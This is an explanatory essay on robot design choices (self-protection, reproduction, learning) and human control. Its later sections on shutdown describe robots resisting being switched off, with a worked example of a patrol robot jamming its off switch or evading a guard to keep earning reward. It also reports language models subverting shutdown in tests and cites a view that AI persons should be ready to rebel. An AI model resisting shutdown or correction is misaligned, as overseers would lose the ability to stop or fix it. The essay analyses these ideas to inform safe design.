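# Should robots be designed to avoid danger, reproduce or learn? What each choice means for human control

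## The three design choices and what control requires

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, with its own software choosing some of the steps. Welding arms in a car factory barely qualify, since they repeat a motion that an engineer scripted. Autonomous robots leave more to the software; a delivery robot finds its own way along a pavement, and a warehouse arm works out how hard to grip each object. Their designers must also decide whether a robot should avoid damage to itself, whether it should help make more robots, and whether it should keep learning after its owner has put it to work. Each choice directly affects whether people stay in control.

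An ordinary patrol robot might go round a warehouse at night, check the doors, look for leaks and smoke, and report to a guard. *Where Autonomy Works*, a 2026 survey by Rivière and Denain for the research group Epoch AI, found robots already inspecting infrastructure and carrying goods commercially, while most handling and assembly work remained in the laboratory.

The designer could build this robot to avoid danger, so that it turns back from smoke and returns to its charger before the battery runs out. Danger avoidance becomes self-preservation if the robot acts to keep operating whatever the threat, including a guard who has come to switch it off. A different designer might have the robot help build more patrol robots when it isn't on patrol. The extreme case is self-replication, in which a machine makes a working copy of itself. Or the robot could learn from its rounds, so that by March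 it no longer behaves quite as it did when the owner tested it in January.

### How a robot chooses its actions

In robotics, a policy is the rule that determines a robot's actions from its inputs, which are its own state, its sensor readings and its instructions (Construction Physics, *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*). An engineer can write a policy by hand, such as "if the battery falls below 20 per cent, go to the charger", but increasingly a computer learns it instead.

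In reinforcement learning, the software learns by trial and error. The designer picks a reward, a number that the software receives after each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total over time. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the total is $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

Suppose the patrol robot earns +1 for each checkpoint and −20 for a fall, and one checkpoint lies at the top of a wet ramp. If the robot falls on one attempt in ten and misses the checkpoint when it falls, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, and a well-trained policy skips it. At a 3 per cent risk, an attempt is worth +0.37 and the robot climbs. Its caution comes from the two reward values, not from a rule about ramps. If the designer had set the penalty for a fall at −5, the robot would climb even at the 10 per cent risk.

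Robots can also learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model learns from the recordings (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Scientific American, 2026).

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were first used in robotics as planners. Google's SayCan (2022) could split cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to produce the movements, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Understanding Robots). A year later, Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output gripper positions directly. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes an early trial in which researchers asked the robot to move a Coke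 can to Taylor Swift. The robot moved it towards her photograph, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data.

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions and software or a robot body carries them out. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, put several language models in charge of simulated walking robots, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. The behavior of a warehouse patrol robot that runs this way depends partly on a model that another company trained, mostly for unrelated purposes.

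### Four abilities that make up control

It helps to split control into four abilities: to predict the robot, to stop it, to correct it, and to say who is responsible for it. People may have some of these without others. For example, a robot can be easy to stop but very hard to predict.

Predicting what a robot will do depends mostly on testing, and test results carry over poorly to new places. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a walking robot that handled almost every floor but tripped on a high-friction carpet. It also describes a warehouse system whose performance suffered badly because its simulation wrongly assumed that workers would always go to the nearest robot. Testing a language model in chat also may not show how it will behave when it controls a robot. The evaluation firm Robocurve connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a pair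 of robot arms and gave it hazardous instructions, such as jamming a metal screwdriver into a toaster. Astra attempted 97 out of 100 and refused none, as Leong (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*. Robocurve's co-founder noted that such models consistently refuse harmful requests in a chat window.

Stopping a robot safely can take more than cutting its motors. That is enough for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but a legged robot halfway down a staircase would fall on anyone below, so it has to reach a safe posture and hold it. Someone also has to be watching so that the stop command arrives before the harm occurs, and the command has to work even when the robot's policy would choose another action.

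To correct a robot's future behavior, an engineer can edit a hand-written rule directly, but a learned policy has to be retrained. A habit such as taking corners too fast isn't stored in any one of the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Understanding Robots reports that π0, a widely used type of robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion of them. After retraining, the engineer has to test the model again because other behavior may have changed too.

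If the patrol robot knocks down a cleaner, those who might be responsible include the owner, the manufacturer, the firm that trained the model, and possibly a remote supervisor. A December 2026 report in the Hindustan Times mentions companies that use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots. Writers on responsibility use the term "meaningful human control" to mean, roughly, that a system responds to human reasons and that its conduct traces back to a person who understands it.

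The three design choices put these abilities at risk in different ways. Danger avoidance mostly threatens the ability to stop the robot, because a policy that avoids whatever ends the patrol may also avoid the off switch. A robot that builds robots increases the number of machines that a stop command or a correction has to reach. Learning makes old test results out of date. But each choice can also help control. Danger avoidance can keep a patrol robot from burning out at the bottom of a stairwell, where it couldn't take orders. Fifty identical copies need less testing than fifty different machines, and a guard can correct a robot that learns by showing it a better route. A flat yes or no to any of the three would be hard to defend without first looking at how designers build them.

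### From Butler to Clarke

Writers considered much of this before anyone could build the machines. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", but that until machines developed reproductive organs, they would depend on people even for the "continuance of their species". Butler wavered on how long that would last. In one passage he says that machines will always need people to produce them. A few lines later he says they may develop reproductive organs after all, because this would serve human interests and machinery already helps to make machinery. I think most engineers would now agree that the second argument is better, since it requires only human demand for such machines, not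 ambition on the machines' part.

Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He concluded that if this had already become impossible, human servitude had begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this.

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play that made the word "robot" famous, includes both self-protection and reproduction. Čapek wrote it in 1920 and it opened in Prague the next year, according to Seton Hill University's page on the play. In the 1923 English version, the robots are artificial workers that have no fear of ceasing to move and feel almost no bodily pain. A robot will put its hand into a machine and break a finger because it doesn't hurt. Dr. Gall, who runs the physiological department, is therefore making pain nerves as "an automatic protection against damage". Nobody worries about the robots learning, and the managers let missionaries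 and anarchists preach to them because they believe a robot remembers everything but does nothing with it.

The disaster in the play comes from a separate change. Gall secretly alters the formula to make a few hundred robots more like people, and nobody checks his changes. These robots lead a revolt that leaves one human alive. The robots then find that they cannot replace themselves because the formula is gone.

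Isaac Asimov's *Runaround* (1942) ranks three rules for robots. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Because self-protection ranks below obedience, it seems the patrol robot would stop when the guard orders it to.

In the story, an engineer on Mercury casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool where the gases would corrode the robot. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law. The laws act as opposing forces in the robot's brain. Let $w$ be the pull of the order and $k\,d(r)$ the push of the danger at distance $r$ from the pool, where $d$ grows as the robot gets closer and $k$ is the strength of the Third Law. Speedy advances while $w > k\,d(r)$, retreats while $w < k\,d(r)$,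 and ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two are equal. A larger $k$ only widens the circle. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would not circle, because any order would outweigh any danger to the robot. A reward that adds points for obedience and subtracts points for damage has the same structure as Speedy's brain, so real robots could have the same problem. The engineers get Speedy back only when one of them walks out into lethal sunlight and brings the First Law into play, but a stop function should not depend on someone risking their life.

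A strict ranking also causes problems. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* cites Asimov's later story *The Bicentennial Man*, in which bullies order a robot to take itself apart and it has to obey. Anyone can misuse a robot that must obey every human, so a patrol robot needs some way to tell the guard from a burglar. *Robot Be Good* offers the alternative of weighing duties case by case. Its imagined care robot goes off to recharge when its batteries run low and no resident needs it. This approach is sensible for recharging, but it brings back the weights that trapped Speedy.

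In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian information-technology consultant, treated Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment in engineering. He found that the robots behave as if they followed several unstated laws, and he wrote them down. A Meta-Law forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions. A Procreation Law forbids it to help design or make another robot unless the laws will govern that one too. The extended Law Three still puts self-protection below the higher laws but adds a duty for a robot to protect its robotic superior. Clarke reposted that wording in *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (2025), in reply to news that language models had subverted shutdown commands in tests.

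Clarke doubted that such laws would work as engineering. Checking that robots comply gets harder once other robots design and build them, and people who hand over control may be unable to take it back. Values end up spread through a system and can't be replaced like a part, so Clarke wanted some mechanism for humans to impose changes. Clarke also expected robots to resist the scrapping of old models, in line with the Third Law. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same article, where Clarke interprets the Second Law as requiring a robot to obey an order to be dismantled. The two are consistent only if nobody has given a clear order, or if a manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law, as Speedy's makers did.

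### Robots in late 2026

General language models can now direct robot arms, which surprised many roboticists. Understanding Robots reports that the success rate on one task, placing a block in a bowl, rose from 5 per cent with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra specifies the gripper's positions itself, but it pauses for seconds between movements. It is also far too large to run on board, so a patrol robot that relied on it would need a smaller local model for when the connection drops.

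The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell 72 per cent, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times report. One of the first humanoids that the roboticist Ludovic Righetti worked with cost around $1m new in the mid-2000s; an equivalent machine now costs about $50,000. But more than 60 per cent of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 still went to entertainment, data collection or research rather than ordinary work.

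Reliability is a large part of the reason. It is much easier to make a robot that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and repeats a task 300 times a day fails 15 times a day, and a job that needs 20 such steps in a row succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. Practice in simulation is quick and cheap, but it produces what Jim Fan of the chipmaker Nvidia calls the "blind gymnast", a robot that performs a routine well until something unexpected, such as a kerb or a small child, gets in the way.

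Robots are much better at moving around than at handling objects. In November 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to drive a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and they racked five dishes across 90 dishwasher trials. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 overall.

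So present engineering could produce a patrol robot that avoids damage or learns from its rounds. A robot that assembles other patrol robots is further off, though how much further is disputed. In the Hindustan Times report, Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts that a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years. Gajewski has a company to promote, and the dishwasher results don't support his forecast. The block-in-bowl results support it a little, since one leading model failed at that task almost every time and another succeeded almost every time.

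## How robots are built to protect themselves

The simplest protection is a fixed rule that links a sensor reading directly to a movement, which roboticists call a reflex. A typical robot vacuum cleaner has infrared sensors on its underside that shine light at the floor and measure how much comes back. At the top of a staircase, very little light returns, so the reading falls below a threshold that an engineer chose. The wheels then stop and reverse before the slower route-planning software can respond.

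Returning to the charger works in much the same way, except that the engineer has to leave enough charge for the journey. Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, chose this reserve for a small wheeled robot in an arena about two metres long. Three-quarters of the robot's timed crossings took 45 seconds or less, and they calculated that a 45-second crossing needed 2.0 units of charge. They set the robot to return when its charge fell to 2.5 units, which allowed for 54 seconds.

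The main reason to give robots protective reflexes is economic. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher points out that a robot without them would have needless collisions, burns and electrical faults, and would never go for repairs. Avoiding damage and seeking repairs don't require a fear of death, and Fisher doubts that his vacuum cleaner has one.

Fixed rules are also easy to predict and correct, but they fail in places the engineer didn't think of. Black carpet reflects so little infrared light that some robot vacuum cleaners stop at its edge as if it were a drop. Two rules can also require opposite movements, for instance when the only charger is in a room that is too hot for the robot.

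### Putting a price on damage

A designer can instead assign a penalty to damage, which the software weighs against everything else. Suppose the patrol robot can take a safe 90-second route or a 60-second route across a loading bay, with a 2 per cent chance of colliding with a forklift. If the designer sets the collision penalty at 2,000 seconds of delay, the short route counts as 60 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 100 seconds, so the robot takes the safe route. With a penalty of 1,000 seconds, the short route counts as 80 seconds and the robot crosses the bay. In a planner like this one, a new penalty takes effect on the next trip. In reinforcement learning, the penalty is part of the reward, as on the wet ramp, so a new one takes effect only after retraining.

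It is harder to say what else belongs in the sum. Fisher proposes that a robot should judge each action by

$$\kappa_1\varphi_1 + \kappa_2\varphi_2 + \kappa_3\varphi_3,$$

where $\varphi_1$ is the cost to the health of the people whom the action affects, $\varphi_2$ is the cost to their wider well-being, including their property, and $\varphi_3$ is the cost of damage to the robot's mind. The $\kappa$s are weights. The robot's body doesn't appear, because Fisher considers it cheap to replace. The robot may take any action that doesn't make the total worse. (Fisher actually writes "does not decrease", but since these are costs he presumably means "increase".)

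With finite weights, a large enough loss to the robot outweighs a small injury to a person, and Fisher accepts that such a machine won't always put a person first. Fisher considers Asimov's Second Law a form of speciesism and deliberately leaves obedience out of the formula, so a guard's order to stop counts only if ignoring it would harm someone. A designer could add a penalty for disobedience, but a high enough penalty for damage would offset it, as it did for Asimov's Speedy.

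### A rover that runs away

Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, combined scores with rules in a simulated delivery rover that had a drone chasing it. The rover's software computed

$$r = 0.25\,r_d + 0.25\,r_p + 0.25\,r_v + 0.25\,r_b,$$

from changes in the drone's distance, noise and speed and from the state of the rover's own battery. Above one threshold the rover drove towards its destination at double speed. Above a second it zigzagged, and above a third it made for a hiding place. The designers took these responses from prey animals. They also considered playing dead, which for a rover means shutting down for a while when children harass it, and dropping the parcel to distract a thief, but they tested neither.

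One experiment ran every combination of three rover versions and two kinds of drone in 150 random layouts, for 900 runs in all. The persistent drone never gave up, while the cautious one turned back to save its battery.

| Rover (150 runs per drone) | Persistent drone: delivered | Persistent drone: caught | Cautious drone: delivered | Cautious drone: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three responses | 116 | 32 | 143 | 6 |
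| Fleeing only | 138 | 12 | 145 | 2 |
| No self-protection | 138 | 11 | 145 | 5 |

The rover with the most protection did worst. Against the persistent drone, the full set of responses saved 8 of the 11 rovers that the drone caught when they did nothing, but it lost 29 of the 138 that would have got through. Sometimes the hiding place was nearer the drone. Some rovers also shuttled between the hiding place and the destination as the score rose and fell, the same problem Speedy had. Chiu and colleagues still conclude that autonomous systems need self-preservation, largely because the responses often left the rover further from the drone. A delivery company would care more about deliveries, and fleeing produced no more deliveries than carrying on as normal.

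The scoring may partly explain this result. The published formula for the drone's approach divides by the spread of the readings when it should divide by the spread of the times, so a drone that approaches slowly scores higher than one that approaches fast. The thresholds of 0.2, 30 and 40 are also odd, because each reading was supposed to lie between 0 and 1. If the simulation used this formula, the study is weak evidence either for or against self-protection.

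The four readings also don't identify who is approaching, and better arithmetic would not fix this. A guard hurrying towards a robot to switch it off would raise such a score much as a thief would.

### Keeping charge and temperature within bounds

Living bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits needed for survival, which biologists call homeostasis. Robots have rough counterparts to these quantities. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey by Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, compares a robot's energy level to blood sugar and its mechanical integrity to that of a body that can feel pain.

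A homeostatic robot has a set point $h_i^*$ for each internal variable $h_i$. Its drive is a measure of how far it is from all of them, and a common choice is the weighted squared distance:

$$D = \sum_i w_i\,(h_i^* - h_i)^2.$$

The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this reward for a more general family of distances.

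A patrol robot, for example, might have set points of 80 per cent charge and a motor temperature of 40 °C, both weighted 0.01. Its drive at charge $c$ and temperature $T$ is then $0.01(80-c)^2 + 0.01(T-40)^2$. The designer also gives it 20 points for each round of the warehouse. A round uses 10 percentage points of charge and warms the motors from 40 to 45 °C. The same time on the charger adds 20 percentage points, up to a limit of 80 per cent, and leaves the motors at 40 °C.

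At 70 per cent charge the drive is 1. A patrol round would raise it to 4.25, so the round is worth 20 − 3.25 = 16.75 points. Charging is worth only 1, so the robot patrols. At 30 per cent the drive is 25. Another round would raise it to 36.25 and is worth 20 − 11.25 = 8.75 points, but charging would lower the drive to 9 and is worth 16, so the robot stops patrolling and goes to charge. The choice changes because squaring makes a 10-point loss of charge raise the drive much more when the battery is already low.

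If the robot looks only one step ahead, it switches from patrolling to recharging when its battery falls to about 42 per cent, although nobody wrote that figure into the program. If a manager who wants more patrolling raises the reward for a round to 30 points, the switch moves down to about 25 per cent, and the robot becomes more likely to run out of power somewhere awkward. The engineer can still calculate these effects in advance, but doing so takes more work than reading a rule, and it would take even more work for a policy that had learned to look many steps ahead.

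Designers can make a robot's drive to maintain its charge respond more strongly to a shortage than to an excess. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) penalizes too much charge half as heavily as too little, because the robot's run ends when its battery is empty but not when it is full.

Paying a robot for improvement might seem to invite a trick, in which it runs itself down so that it can earn points by recovering. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) contains a proof that rules this out when later rewards count for less. If time runs continuously and the reward is the rate at which the drive falls, integration by parts gives

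$$\int_0^\infty \gamma^t\,\bigl(-D'(t)\bigr)\,dt = D(0) + \ln\gamma \int_0^\infty \gamma^t D(t)\,dt.$$

Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $\ln\gamma$ is negative, so the only way to increase the total reward is to keep the drive low. The loss from running down counts for more than the later gain because it comes first.

Stovold and colleagues tried a different kind of homeostatic controller on their wheeled robot. The robot and the lamps in its arena were real, but software simulated the charge and temperature so that a flat battery wouldn't erase the data. During training, the robot learned which lamp colour went with charging and which with heat. To choose between its needs, it ran a small simulation of a flock that drifted between two attraction points, one for each need. As the charge fell, the charging point attracted the flock more strongly, and once enough of the flock had gathered there,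 the robot headed for the matching lamp.

In the harder of two experiments, the charger was under the hot lamp, so the robot had to heat up to charge. The flock controller failed in 1 of 13 runs, and a controller with fixed thresholds failed in 6 of 13. Each run lasted at most 29 minutes, the longest the camera could record. This is decent evidence that weighing needs against each other can work better than separate rules, but the rules may have been poor ones. They made the robot escape from heat at 25 units, although it didn't fail until 55. The easier experiment, with the charger and heat under separate lamps, is hard to use. According to the text, the flock controller survived longer, but the table lists the longer runs under the fixed thresholds, probably because somebody swapped the column labels.

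### Man and Damasio's vulnerable machines

A robot's charge and temperature are easy to measure, but damage is harder to detect because it can occur anywhere on the body. In 2019 Markvicka and colleagues described a soft electronic skin that detects and locates damage at several sites. Crowe (2019) reported in *Researchers develop self-healing soft robotics that 'feel pain'* that a University of Cambridge team would combine self-healing materials with machine learning. "Pain" here can mean only a signal that gives the position and size of a cut. A designer can use that signal in any of the three methods above.

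In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a "meta-goal" of its own, above its particular tasks, as living things do. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio object that this definition doesn't specify whose goals. A living thing has its own, because it has to keep its body within the limits of survival. They propose building soft machines with many senses, which might acquire something like feelings and use them to evaluate what they do.

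Some researchers want robots to be vulnerable, though most engineers would rather make them tough, because a machine that nothing can hurt has nothing at stake in its choices. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) later defined an agent as vulnerable when the state of its body affects its ability to look after that body. A patrol robot is vulnerable in this sense if a low battery slows its motors and so makes the charger harder to reach.

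The argument supports flexible self-maintenance better than it supports a meta-goal. A robot in an unpredictable world has reason to monitor its body and respond to damage that no engineer foresaw. But animals have to rank survival highly partly because nobody repairs or replaces them, whereas a patrol robot has an owner, a service contract and perhaps a spare. It can pursue its owner's goals without having any of its own. The homeostatic robot in the worked example already gives up a patrol to protect itself, under a reward that its designer chose and can change. Ranking self-preservation above the robot's tasks would reverse the order of Asimov's laws and make the robot harder to stop.

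### Whether vulnerability leads to concern for others

Damasio and his colleagues have since argued that vulnerability could also make machines kinder. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that a machine which merely recognises distress and performs sympathy resembles a sociopath, and that preventing this requires artificial vulnerability and full empathy. Crable describes how this might work in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* Designers would have the machine treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health". Bad actions would upset these variables and good ones would steady them. Damasio has obtained a US patent on the idea. As Crable describes it, though, somebody still has to specify which actions are good, and designers face the same problem with an ordinary reward.

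Yoshida and Man put a version of the idea to the test. In their simplest simulation, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. An agent that looks after only itself does best by always eating. The researchers then compared agents that could see the partner's energy with agents whose own drive included the partner's:

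$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

Agents with the coupled drive learned to help, but agents that could only see the partner's state didn't. Agents that had the drive and could also see the partner's state passed food more often when the partner was low on energy. The pattern held when the agents had to carry food along a corridor or across a two-dimensional field, where one agent could revive another that had run out of energy. In one corridor test, the helper had to infer the partner's state from outward signs. The pair lasted about 350 steps when the helper only observed those signs, and about 2,150 when the inferred state also affected its drive.

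These results don't show that vulnerability produces concern. Every agent in the study had its own homeostatic drive, including those that let their partners starve. The second term in the formula, which the researchers added by hand, changed the behaviour. Without the first term, the agent would still have had a reason to feed its partner, so it isn't clear what the agent's own vulnerability contributes.

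Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with a small hand-written controller whose every step can be inspected. In the one-step version, the agent switches from eating to passing when the strength of the coupling, $\lambda$, reaches about 0.91. Helping leaves the helper with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. Helping disappears if Sanyal cuts the coupling, feeds in the wrong partner's energy, or raises the energy needed to stay alive. In the corridor version, a coupling of 0.25 was enough for a rescue when energy needs were low, but at medium and high needs no tested value up to 1.0 led to one.

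Sanyal argues that this differs from a social reward because the planner scores only the agent's own predicted state. But one of the four quantities in that score is the coupled distress, which includes $\lambda$ times the partner's distress, so the difference from an ordinary reward for the partner's welfare seems small.

Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read each other by assuming that a partner shows its internal state exactly as they show their own, which was true in the simulation. That assumption would fail in a warehouse, where a patrol robot can't learn what a cleaner's wince means by monitoring its own battery. Someone would have to teach the robot about people separately, and could then directly penalize it for hurting them, without making it vulnerable at all.

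### What people would owe such a robot

If Man and Damasio's machines had something like feelings, their owners might have duties towards them. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that builders should make sure this never happens. The title is harsher than the argument, since Bryson specifies that "slaves" means owned servants that are not people.

Bryson starts from the fact that people decide what robots are like, either directly or by choosing how they learn. A robot can't mind frustration unless someone programs it to. It can detect abuse, report it, and even avoid the abuser until its owner is told, all without needing to suffer. Builders can therefore make robots that owners owe nothing to, and Bryson thinks they are obliged to. Bryson says a robot's memory should be continuously backed up elsewhere and its body should be easy to replace, so that nobody hesitates to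 save a person over a robot from a burning building. Bryson also worries that armies and companies will blame robots for decisions that are the responsibility of the people in charge.

Danger avoidance fits this view easily because it protects the owner's property. The weak premise is the one about what builders decide. It supports holding builders responsible, since whoever chose the training can answer for the result, but it is less convincing when applied to suffering. An engineer who can't find a robot's habit of cornering too fast among billions of parameters can't easily certify that training produced nothing like distress. Bryson considers artificial suffering technically unlikely, which may be right, but there is no agreed test for it. Backups wouldn't settle the matter either, since they protect a robot from loss but don't affect whether it suffers in the meantime.

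Ownership is a second point of dispute. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that having made a being does not appreciably reduce what we owe it and probably adds to it, as with parents and their children. This counts against Bryson only if the robot has moral standing, and Bryson advises building robots that have none.

Suppose someone designs a conscious robot to enjoy being used up. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) imagine Sun Probe, a conscious and intelligent spacecraft whose first act is to begin a three-day scientific dive into the Sun. Its makers have given it values that put the mission first, and it will die in ecstasy. It knows how it came to have these values and affirms them. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends making happy servants, provided that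 their desires would survive good reflection. On that view, it is hard to see what is wrong with making Sun Probe, since it enjoys its life and stands by its choice.

Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree, although they call Sun Probe the hardest of their cases. They find it easier to condemn a robot butler that would burn off its own legs to make its owner smile, because the butler values its life far less than its owner's even though the two are equals. They conclude that any AI with human-level standing should have a proper appreciation of its own value. Sun Probe doesn't clearly break this rule, because it serves science rather than a master, and some human scientists might accept the same mission.

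Schwitzgebel and Garza object to how Sun Probe got its values. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up among robot parents, goes to school, meets other ways of living and eventually chooses the same dive. The two probes may be identical except for their memories, yet Schwitzgebel and Garza think only Second Probe has had a fair chance to make the choice its own. They therefore want AIs that can reflect on their values as humans do to have time to explore and perhaps change them.

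The argument probably relies too heavily on upbringing. Second Probe didn't choose its parents or its school. If a manufacturer ran the same childhood a thousand times and got a thousand willing solar divers, the childhood would look like a slower way of installing the values. The argument works only if Second Probe had a real chance of turning out otherwise, and a manufacturer who had paid for a solar probe would want to remove that chance.

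Letting an AI revise its own values would also make it harder for humans to control. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that such an AI would be less useful and might pose substantially more risk to human existence, and they allow that it might be wise never to build one. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, goes further and holds that self-respecting persons should be ready to rebel, even violently, if others oppress them enough. Nobody could promise that humans will always be able to stop an AI designed this way without defeating the purpose of giving it that freedom.

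For the patrol robot, the two sides give nearly the same advice. Schwitzgebel and Garza also recommend against creating any AI whose moral standing is unclear, and Bryson wants robots that are clearly tools. A cliff sensor, a penalty for collisions or a sum of squared distances gives little more reason to suspect consciousness than a thermostat's set point does. A robot built to Man and Damasio's plan would be a much harder case, because its designers would be trying to give it something like feelings and a stake in its own survival.

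## Why a robot that protects itself may resist being switched off

A patrol robot can resist being switched off for two reasons. Its designer may have made survival one of its goals, on purpose or by accident. Or its only goal may be to finish its patrol, which it can't do while it is off. An engineer can fix the first problem by changing or deleting the survival goal, but that would not remove resistance that comes from the patrol goal.

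Both Asimov's Third Law and Man and Damasio's meta-goal deliberately include survival, but a designer can also easily make it a goal by accident. Suppose the designer subtracts 50 points whenever the robot loses power, so that it learns to recharge in time. If the software also records a guard's shutdown as a loss of power, the penalty gives the robot a reason to keep away from the guard. The designer can fix this by exempting authorised shutdowns from the penalty and retraining the robot.

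### Resistance without a survival goal

Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known early statement of the other route, using the example of a robot that plays chess. Without special precautions, the robot "will resist being turned off", because it can't play chess when it is off. The argument is meant to be very general. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system.

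In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same argument about a robot that fetches coffee. In his account, the robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, even though it has no built-in wish to survive.

Whether a robot resists being switched off can depend on how long resisting takes. Suppose the patrol robot earns one point per checkpoint and has 20 checkpoints left tonight, with a 30 per cent chance that the guard will switch it off after ten. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 points. If jamming the switch takes as long as visiting one checkpoint, the robot can jam it and still earn 19. A policy that maximizes reward therefore jams the switch, although the robot earns no points for survival itself. If jamming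 takes as long as visiting four checkpoints, it would leave the robot with only 16 points, so the policy leaves the switch alone.

The incentive to resist shutdown is limited, and a large enough penalty for resisting outweighs it. It also exists only if the robot can affect whether it is shut down and its software links avoiding shutdown to points it would earn afterwards. A robot vacuum cleaner with a few reflexes meets neither condition.

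Omohundro applied the same reasoning to correction. If an engineer changes a robot's goal, the robot will become worse at achieving its present one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro also expected a capable system to try to get around any barrier. If its designers gave it an aversion to rewriting its own code, it might build a second program to do the rewriting.

But a robot won't necessarily do something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with most of a person's goals, yet most people don't rob banks, because they care about other things too. A designer could try to give the patrol robot a competing goal by subtracting 5 points for tampering with the switch. Jamming the switch would then be worth 14 points, and the robot would leave it alone. But the penalty has to cover every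 way of staying on. A penalty for tampering wouldn't apply if the robot arranged to be at the far end of the building whenever the guard came looking for it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These examples depend on rewards chosen to make a point. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead proves theorems about which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite list of states plus rules for how each action moves the agent between them. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy outperforms.

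"Most" here means most of the possible ways to shuffle any reward function's numbers among the states. Suppose the patrol robot can end up in the loading bay, the office, the stockroom or the "off" state, and stays there for good. The four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A robot that maximizes its average reward over the long run goes to the state with a reward of 4. That state is "off" in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. With 99 rooms instead of three, staying on would be optimal in 99 per cent of the orders.

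The general theorem covers much more complicated worlds, but its conclusion is weaker. For a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward, at least as many shuffles favour ending up in some other state as favour "off". Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If "game over" is a single state that the player can't leave, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

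They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\bigr],$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, $V^*_R(s)$ is the most that an agent starting there can collect over time, and the average runs over reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state carries. A room with two spots, where the agent can stay put or move freely between them, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Power in this sense means having good options, and it needn't involve power over anybody. Nor is seeking it always optimal. In one small world in the paper's appendix, the move that leads to more power is the best one for only a third of randomly drawn rewards.

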